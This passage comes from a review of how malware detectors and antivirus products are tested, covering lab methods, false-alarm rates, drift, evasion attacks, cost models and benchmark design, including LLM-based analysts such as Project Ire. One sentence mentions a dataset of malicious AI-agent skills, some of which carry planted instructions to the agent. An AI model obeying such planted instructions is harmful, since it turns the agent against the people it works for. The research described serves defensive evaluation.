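Since 2026 the laboratory has removed files that every product caught, oldest first, until 10,000 remain. This makes differences between products easier to see, but a product's score now depends partly on which rivals took part. Even with this change, 14 of the 20 products were in the top group, with two to nine misses each. Avast, AVG and Norton had identical results throughout because they share an engine.

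*Beyond the Hype* (2020) makes a similar complaint about two other laboratories, AV-TEST and SE Labs. It found that their tests seemed too easy to show differences between products, with an industry average of 99.8% on supposedly unknown malware. Bridges and Weber (2023), in *AI ATAC 1*, describe a larger, US Navy-funded test of eight commercial tools, each given 100,000 files, half of them benign. They combined recall, precision, detection time and computing needs into one estimated cost. This is more useful to a buyer than a detection rate, though precision measured on files that are 50% malware is a poor guide to daily use.

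The false alarm figures help rank products but are of little use for planning. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) lists between 2 and 54 false alarms per product but not the number of clean files, so readers can't calculate an FPR. Several alarms on one application count as one. AV-Comparatives argues that the relative number is what matters, since no complete collection of legitimate software exists. Products with more than ten false alarms get lower awards, so a company can't win by flagging everything unfamiliar.

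AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology* describes a test that comes closer to live traffic. The testers open malicious web addresses at the same time on identical machines, one per product. Each product is online and freshly updated. According to AV-Comparatives' *Which settings and conditions are used for your tests?*, most of the samples are only minutes old. Using such fresh samples keeps the test small. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) lists 200 test cases for the two months, so by the 3/*n* rule a product that blocked all of them could still miss 1.5% of such attacks. The check for wrongly blocked software uses about 100 applications, so a product that wrongly blocked none of them could still have an FPR of 3%.

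Antivirus companies have also fought over the rules for testing their products. Harley (2017) recalls licences that forbade publishing test results without permission, and companies that refused to license their products to certain testers. The industry's Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) now has a testing standard. An AMTSO (2025) compliance report lists its criteria, which include sending out the test plan before the test starts and posting the plans of public tests on AMTSO's website. Sharing the plan in advance, like freezing a detector's threshold, helps keep choices from being changed to suit the results.

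### Freezing a product and trying later malware

A retrospective test applies the date rule to finished products. For its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), AV-Comparatives froze 12 products on 3 March 2015, cut them off from the internet and tested them on 1,463 malicious files that first appeared shortly afterwards. Protection ranged from 47% to 99%, a far wider range than in the 2026 test. The best product, Bitdefender, had nine false alarms in the accompanying test on clean files, while Avast stopped only 67% of the malware and had 77 false alarms.

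Some companies objected that their products need the cloud. AV-Comparatives called this a marketing excuse, because cloud services mostly look up files that somebody has already identified, and would have listed most of the samples by the time the test ended. That is a sound reason to disconnect the products when measuring how well they recognise new malware, but customers who are always online get better protection than the result for frozen products suggests. AV-Comparatives ran the test only when enough companies agreed to take part, and the last test listed in its *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* is from 2015.

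SE Labs' *Predictive malware response testing methodology* (2018) works backwards from known attacks to find how early a product could have stopped them. The testers take nine well-known attacks and make four variants of each, giving 45 threats including the originals. They try the newest version of a product first, then progressively older ones until one fails. The date of the oldest version that succeeded is the "earliest predicted date". If a version from January would have stopped an attack from May, the product was four months ahead. The test uses only as many clean files as threats, so even no false positives on 45 clean files would show only that the FPR is below about 7%.

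In *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses*, Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues (2020) criticise tests that reduce a product to its detection rate. They collected 28,875 malicious files and web pages and had VirusTotal scan the new ones every day for 30 days. The average detection rate was above 98% on a set that contained only standard program files, with equal numbers from every malware family. It was much lower on malware collected by a Brazilian incident-response team, three-quarters of which attacked bank customers. An average over balanced families can hide a weakness that matters a great deal in one country.

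Botacin and colleagues found that fewer than half of the new Windows samples had a detection from any engine on the first day, and all had one by day 29. The final 100% is guaranteed because they followed only samples that some engine detected on the last day. That selection left out malware that every engine still missed, so the true first-day figure is lower.

During the month, more than half of the samples also lost a detection by at least one engine, although over 90% of those regained it by the end. Botacin and colleagues therefore propose reporting a product's detection rates on the first day and after 30 days, its response time, the detections it later loses, and two measures of how informative its malware names are.

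Botacin and colleagues acknowledge that VirusTotal is a weak substitute for the products, since its engines can differ from the versions that customers install. VirusTotal also doesn't show whether a product would stop the malware once it runs. In the March 2026 test, Panda's online scans detected 88.2% of the files, but the product stopped 99.17% when the testers ran them. The measures would be more convincing if a laboratory applied them to installed products.

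### Language models as malware analysts

Project Ire, a Microsoft prototype from August 2025, tries to replace the analyst rather than the scanner. A language model uses reverse-engineering tools to take a program apart, collects evidence about what each part does, and decides whether the file is malicious. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports two tests:

| Files | Precision | Recall | FPR |
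|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection of Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems could not classify | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

The system could have improved its score on the driver test by recognising where each driver came from, because the malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers use and the benign ones came from Windows Update. The hard files are better evidence. They were all newer than the language models' training data, and they were awaiting expert review, so Microsoft could get a verdict on the files the system passed as well as those it flagged.

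The three rates for the hard files imply that about 55% of them were malware. Out of 4,000 files, the system would flag about 570 malicious and 70 benign ones, which is useful to analysts with a long queue. It would call the other 3,360 benign, but nearly half of those would be malware. An alarm from Project Ire on such a file is therefore strong evidence of malware, while a benign verdict barely lowers the chance that the file is malicious. In a queue with only 10% malware, just 42% of its alarms would be correct at the same recall and FPR.

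The expert verdicts may also contain errors. In Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, describes several cases in which the system contradicted a human expert and was right. If some of the 70 false alarms were such cases, the real FPR is lower than 4%.

Newer models would probably catch more, but field figures for them are hard to find. In August 2026, Microsoft's *Project Ire* still gave only the driver results and described the system's release in Microsoft Defender as a future step. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* covers only two papers on malware detection, and one of them presents the attack system LAMLAD.

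Laboratory tests from 2026 suggest that language models still struggle with hard files. *Reveree* (2026) tested language-model agents on reverse-engineering puzzles. On the difficult ones, the agents worked out how a program was structured but not what it did, and a larger budget or more reasoning helped them solve few more. In one of the two puzzle collections, models could produce answers from the descriptions alone, without analysing the program. A fair field test of a newer analyst therefore needs files from after its training cutoff and an expert verdict on every file, as Microsoft's test had.

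## Research still needed before reported accuracy can be trusted

Security researchers have known about most of these problems for years. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) explained that machine learning is hard to use for detecting network intrusions, partly because errors have serious consequences, network traffic is diverse, attackers adapt, and detectors are difficult to evaluate. In 2023, Cavallaro and colleagues were still explaining, in *Are Machine Learning Models for Malware Detection Ready for Prime Time?*, why laboratory results for malware detectors often don't hold up in practice. A review of machine learning on security data by Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues discusses similar problems and adds late labels and poor data collection.

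Some remedies are easy. In the survey by Arp and colleagues, unsuitable measures and settings tuned on the test set were each called easy to avoid by 62% of the researchers. They thought most other pitfalls took more effort, and 92% agreed that laboratory-only evaluation is common. Most of the remaining work needs other people's files, analysts or customers, so a single research group cannot do it alone.

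### Do benchmark rankings hold in real use?

A benchmark with inflated scores could still be useful if the detector that ranks first on it also ranks first in use. Few studies have checked whether the rankings match.

The closest study is *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It examines detectors that judge a program by what it does when it runs, such as which files it opens. Researchers usually record this behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, but an antivirus product has to judge programs on customers' computers. The study used about a million recordings that an antivirus company made on customers' computers in 2018. They cover 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs that the company's earlier checks had failed to classify.

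They trained three kinds of neural network, each based on a published detector. These are the recall figures at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%:

| Trained on | Tested on | Short action sequences | Convolution and attention | Attention only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox 1 | Sandbox 1 | 95.0% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| Sandbox 1 | Customers' computers | 11.2% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| Sandbox 2 | Sandbox 2 | 92.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
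| Sandbox 2 | Customers' computers | 7.5% | 6.3% | 11.4% |
| Customers' computers | Customers' computers | 49.5% | 43.5% | 42.8% |

For the first sandbox, the three networks ranked in the same order in the laboratory and in the field. For the second, the network that ranked last in the laboratory ranked first in the field. Three networks would rank in the same order by chance one time in six, so the agreement is weak evidence. The reversal is also weak evidence, because the field test had only about 400 malicious programs, so a four-point lead amounts to about 16 of them. All the figures are somewhat optimistic, because Kaya and colleagues chose each network's settings using test files.

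*Firenze* (Soman, Torkamani and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case at Amazon Web Services. An updated detector of malicious web domains had a slightly higher ROC AUC than the old one on labelled domains, 0.985 against 0.984. But the system scores up to a billion domains a day, and only a few million have labels. The team therefore wrote "markers", which are simple rules that vote malicious or benign, or abstain. One votes malicious if a domain appears on a list of known abused domains, and another votes benign if the domain is popular. The 10,000 domains that the old detector rated most suspicious had an average marker score of 0.62, on a scale from −1 (benign) to 1 (malicious). The update's top 10,000 averaged 0.52. The update was better at recognising harmless domains but worse at finding malicious ones, and the test on labelled domains had not shown this.

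Detectors can rank similarly on two public benchmarks but differently on other apps. In the yearly tests by Chow and colleagues, five Android detectors came in almost the same order on APIGraph as on Transcendent, with MalScan last. But when they trained and tested the five on Google Play apps alone, MalScan came first, with an F1 of 0.84 against 0.81 for HCC. That experiment used a random split, which may have helped MalScan.

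A study could settle whether benchmark rankings predict performance in deployment by freezing at least ten detectors, ranking them on several public benchmarks, and then running them silently at several companies over the same months. With ten detectors, a rank correlation above about 0.65 between the benchmark and company results would be unlikely to arise by chance. The ten should include several that score almost equally well on the benchmarks, because buyers have trouble choosing between those.

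### Files and malware shares that companies hold

Antivirus companies can collect recordings from customers because they have the infrastructure, the users and the users' permission, but researchers usually have none of these. Kaya and colleagues found fewer than 10% of the customers' programs in public sources, and most of the ones they found were malware.

The programs also differed from those in public collections. Among the field test programs, 27.7% had one to 19 detections on VirusTotal, compared with 15.9% of the sandbox test programs. Many researchers discard such files. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted the sandbox test to resemble the programs that get past a product's earlier checks, recall fell from 95% to about 60%. The best sandbox-trained network's recall was about 17% on customers' computers, so the mix of programs accounts for nearly half of the loss. Training on recordings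 from customers' computers helped most but still missed about half of the malware.

Kaya and colleagues offer to run other researchers' detectors on the company's data, so the data don't have to be published. This is a good model for sharing, but the recordings come from one company and are eight years old.

Measuring the share of files that are malware requires less access to data. For Android apps, the estimates given earlier run from under 1% to nearly 19%. For files on ordinary networks, *Beyond the Hype* uses 1.16%, from a study of files at 10,000 internet addresses. A company could publish the number of new distinct files it sees each month, by file type, and how many of them it judges malicious 90 days later, without releasing the files. Several companies would need to do this, using the same counting method, because a bank's computers and a teenager's phone receive different files.

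Researchers disagree about how much to rely on public benchmarks and how much on companies' private tests. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark and find its mistakes, as Moon and colleagues did with ThreaTrace's scoring code. But public files age, and developers gradually fit their detectors to them. A company has the right files, but it also chooses which ones to use and may sell a competing product, and outsiders can't check the result. Running outside detectors on a company's private data keeps much of the benefit of both, provided that an independent auditor can inspect a sample of the files and labels. Researchers would then use public benchmarks mainly to develop detectors and find errors, and private tests to support claims about which detector is best.

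### Labels that antivirus engines did not supply

Antivirus engines share some of their mistakes, and a detector trained on their verdicts learns those mistakes. Researchers have tried three other sources of labels.

**Expert reports.** Bai and colleagues took their labels from 276 published analyses of Android malware. Most of the largest contributors are security companies, and several of them also have engines on VirusTotal, so the labels are not fully independent of the industry. Two companies, Zimperium and Lookout, supplied just over half of the apps. Reports can also take a long time to appear. Only about 11% of the apps were in one within 30 days of first upload to VirusTotal, and 28% took more than a year. Experts sometimes disagree. Bai and colleagues left out one app because a Kaspersky report assigns it to the Youzicheng family and an IBM report assigns it to Cookiethief. Analysts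 rarely write reports about harmless apps, so this method supplies no goodware.

Guo and colleagues ran the AI-agent skills they had generated to check that the skills behaved as intended. They confirmed this for 94.5% of the skills that carried malicious code, but for only 75.8% of those that relied on instructions to the agent. A dataset built this way can therefore contain too few attacks of the kind that is hard to confirm. The problem is worse for ordinary malware. Kaya and colleagues cite an estimate that 40% to 80% of it tries to evade sandboxes, so a program that does nothing harmful in a sandbox may still be malicious.

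**Markers.** Soman and colleagues also tried their method on Windows files. Their five markers included nonsensical section names, an unusually small number of imported functions, and a trusted signature, which counts as a vote for benign. They compared a neural network with boosted trees, both trained on EMBER files from before December 2017. The two had nearly identical ROC AUCs on files from that month. On unlabelled files from 2018, the markers ranked the trees higher. Labelled files from the same year gave the same order, with ROC AUCs of 0.937 for the trees and 0.917 for the network, but those labels again came from antivirus engines. Markers also only rank detectors and don't measure recall or FPR. The ranking can be biased towards a detector that relies on the same signs as the markers, since packed files often import few functions whether or not they are malicious.

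The missing study is a manual audit in which analysts judge whether files are malware without knowing how many detections each has. They would examine 300 random files from each of five groups, with 0, 1, 2–3, 4–14 and 15 or more detections. This would estimate the share of malware in each group to within about six percentage points. At ten hours per file, the 1,500 files would take 15,000 hours, or about seven and a half years of one person's work. A group of large security companies could manage that fairly easily, but it would be a lot of work for a university.

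Such an audit would largely settle whether files with two or three detections belong in the malicious class. It would be less useful for files with no detections, because 300 of them are too few to check an FPR of 0.1%. The analysts could partly make up for this by focusing on undetected files that several learned detectors flag, but they would still miss malware that also evades those detectors. They would have to repeat the audit every few years because the engines change.

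### Drift and attack in the same test

*EXE-Bench* measures both drift and attacks, but its attacks alter only files from the same period as the training data. Herzog and colleagues assume that files change naturally and that nobody targets the detector. A detector in use faces drift and attacks at once, and adding the accuracy lost to each may misestimate the combined loss.

Suppose a new detector catches 95% of current malware, or 60% if an attacker has altered it, and a year later catches 70% of unaltered new malware. If drift and alteration reduce detection independently, the year-old detector would catch 95% × (70/95) × (60/95), or about 44%, of altered new malware. The real figure could be 20% if the year-old detector scores most files close to its decision threshold, so that small alterations are enough to evade it. It could be 55% if most of the malware that alteration would hide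 is malware the year-old detector misses anyway.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) is an early attempt to combine drift adaptation with robustness to attacks. It tests AdvDA, a detector that is regularly updated to represent older, labelled malware and newer, mostly unlabelled malware in similar ways. It attacks AdvDA with PGD, which uses the detector's gradients, and MalGuise, which does not. Defences built against PGD gave no protection against MalGuise, and defences built against MalGuise left the detector fully vulnerable to PGD. Testing an updated detector against one attack may therefore reveal little about its resistance to others.

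A fuller experiment would measure recall on old and new files, each with and without an attack, at a threshold fixed beforehand. It would then repeat the attack after each monthly update, with the altered files from earlier months included in the training data. This would show whether regular retraining makes evasion harder over time or only gives attackers a new detector to evade each month, which nobody knows.

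Researchers have not settled whether attack tests or tests under ordinary conditions deserve priority. Arp and colleagues call attack tests a mandatory part of security research and recommend assuming that the attacker knows the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues reply that real attackers mostly use simple tricks. Kaya and colleagues' results support putting ordinary conditions first, since recall fell by more than 70 points although nobody was attacking those particular networks. The two are hard to separate, however, because much of what researchers call drift comes from malware writers changing their files to get past existing products.

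Tests of a new method in a research paper should probably start with representative files and a split by date, because these affect every detector and take less work than building a good attack. That order makes less sense for a product about to be installed on millions of computers, because attackers have much more to gain from evading it.

### A benchmark that keeps collecting

Every fixed test set ages, and language models may learn about its files during pretraining. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) discusses the same problem for AI agents that do security work. Testing agents on live systems keeps the tasks fresh, but it makes results harder to compare over time and can do damage. The paper suggests combining a stable set of tasks with a changing one.

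A version for malware could work like this:

1. Developers submit their detectors, with thresholds, before the month begins.
2. The operator collects that month's new files, much as Joyce and colleagues did every week for EMBER2024, but with a realistic malware share.
3. The detectors score the files immediately, without internet access.
4. The operator labels the files after 90 days and publishes the results together with each detector's score for each file.
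5. The operator also runs every detector on a fixed set of older files, which shows whether a change in scores comes from the detectors or from the month's files.

Because the operator runs the detectors where the files are stored, it never has to distribute copyrighted software. This also avoids losing files over time, as happened with EMBER's benign files. The operator would still need permission to store commercial programs, and companies might refuse to hand over in-house software. Limiting the goodware to open-source programs would solve the legal problem but make the test less realistic, since detectors can fail on software built with unfamiliar tools. Companies that sell detectors might also be reluctant to hand them over.

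The other obstacle is money, because the operator would need staff and a costly VirusTotal licence. Entry fees are the simplest source, but they give the operator a reason to keep the entrants happy. Related tests have had public funding: the EU funded the ELSA competition, and the US Navy funded a comparison of commercial tools. It seems better to cover the core costs with public money and charge fees only for extra services.

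A one-year pilot with ten detectors would show whether the expense is justified. If the detectors ranked in the same order on the monthly files as on the fixed set, a cheap benchmark renewed every few years would be enough. If the order kept changing, buyers would have good reason to pay for fresh results.

### What an error costs

Recall at a fixed FPR does not say whether catching 5% more malware is worth a thousand extra false alarms. A cost measure does. If *N* files arrive a year, a share *p* of them is malicious, each missed malicious file costs *M*, and each false alarm costs *T*, then:

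yearly cost = *N* × [*p*(1 − *R*)*M* + (1 − *p*)*FT*]

where *R* is recall and *F* is the FPR. *Beyond the Hype* uses 125,000 files a year, a malware share of 1.16%, and about $70 for a false alarm. Take two invented detectors. Detector A has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%, and detector B has 95% and 1%.

| | Malware missed per year | False alarms per year | Cost of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
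| Detector A | 145 | 124 | about $8,600 |
| Detector B | 73 | 1,236 | about $86,500 |

B misses about 72 fewer malicious files than A but costs about $78,000 more in false alarms. Leaving aside the cost of handling true alarms, B is the better choice if a missed file costs more than about $1,070 on average. A company that loses a few hundred dollars reinstalling a computer would do better with A, while a hospital that fears ransomware would do better with B.

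Nobody knows *M* very well. Bridges and Weber describe an earlier test of commercial detectors in which the winner depended on the assumed cost of missed malware. A signature-based product won if all missed malware cost the same, while products with machine learning won if a new, unknown attack could cost far more than a known one.

The timing of detection makes the estimate harder. *Beyond the Hype* assumes that the damage from an attack starts at zero, rises quickly and then levels off. Detecting an attack very late can then cost a company more than missing it, because the company suffers nearly all the damage and also pays someone to investigate.

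A cost estimate can also show that a product isn't worth buying at any price. In an example from *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a company should spend at most $56,970 a year on a tool, based on the Gordon–Loeb rule that spending on protection should not exceed about 37% of the expected loss. Running the tool costs $54,785, which leaves at most $2,185 for the subscription. The paper concludes that the tool is a good investment if a one-time adjustment can remove most of the false alarms, and a terrible one otherwise.

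Someone with no product to sell would have to collect better figures for *M* and *T* from incident records and analysts' time sheets at many organisations. Insurers may already have some of the data on losses. Until such figures exist, a paper can report the value of *M* at which the preferred detector changes, so that readers only have to decide whether their own losses are above or below it.

### Which rules should be fixed

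Since costs differ between users, each tester could set their own rules. Arp and colleagues take this approach to performance measures, and give no general guidelines because the right choice depends on the application. Chow and colleagues prefer fixed rules, and use the word "must" in their recommendations on dates, app stores, VirusTotal thresholds and yearly splits.

Researchers who choose their own test settings tend to end up, deliberately or not, with ones that suit their detector. Fixed rules limit this and make results from different papers comparable. But a rule can be wrong for a particular use, or wrong altogether. For example, a rule that takes publication dates from a central store would not work for Windows programs, which have no such store. Fixed rules can also conflict with each other. Arp and colleagues say that testers must not remove files with uncertain labels from the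 test set, but the threshold of two detections that Chow and colleagues require normally leaves out every file with exactly one.

It is reasonable to fix the rules that no use could justify breaking, such as the ban on training with files from after the test period. The malware share, the false-alarm limit and the weight given to an error should depend on the detector's use, as long as the tester writes them down before seeing any results. It is too early to either fix the VirusTotal threshold or let it vary by use, because the right value depends on an audit that nobody has done. Until then, reporting results at several thresholds is safer than requiring one.

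An experiment could also test the rules. Several teams would receive the same detectors and files. Half would follow the fixed rules, and the other half would design a test for a stated use. Each team would predict the detectors' recall and false alarms at a company, which would then run the detectors silently for three months. The approach with the more accurate predictions would be the stronger candidate for the standard.
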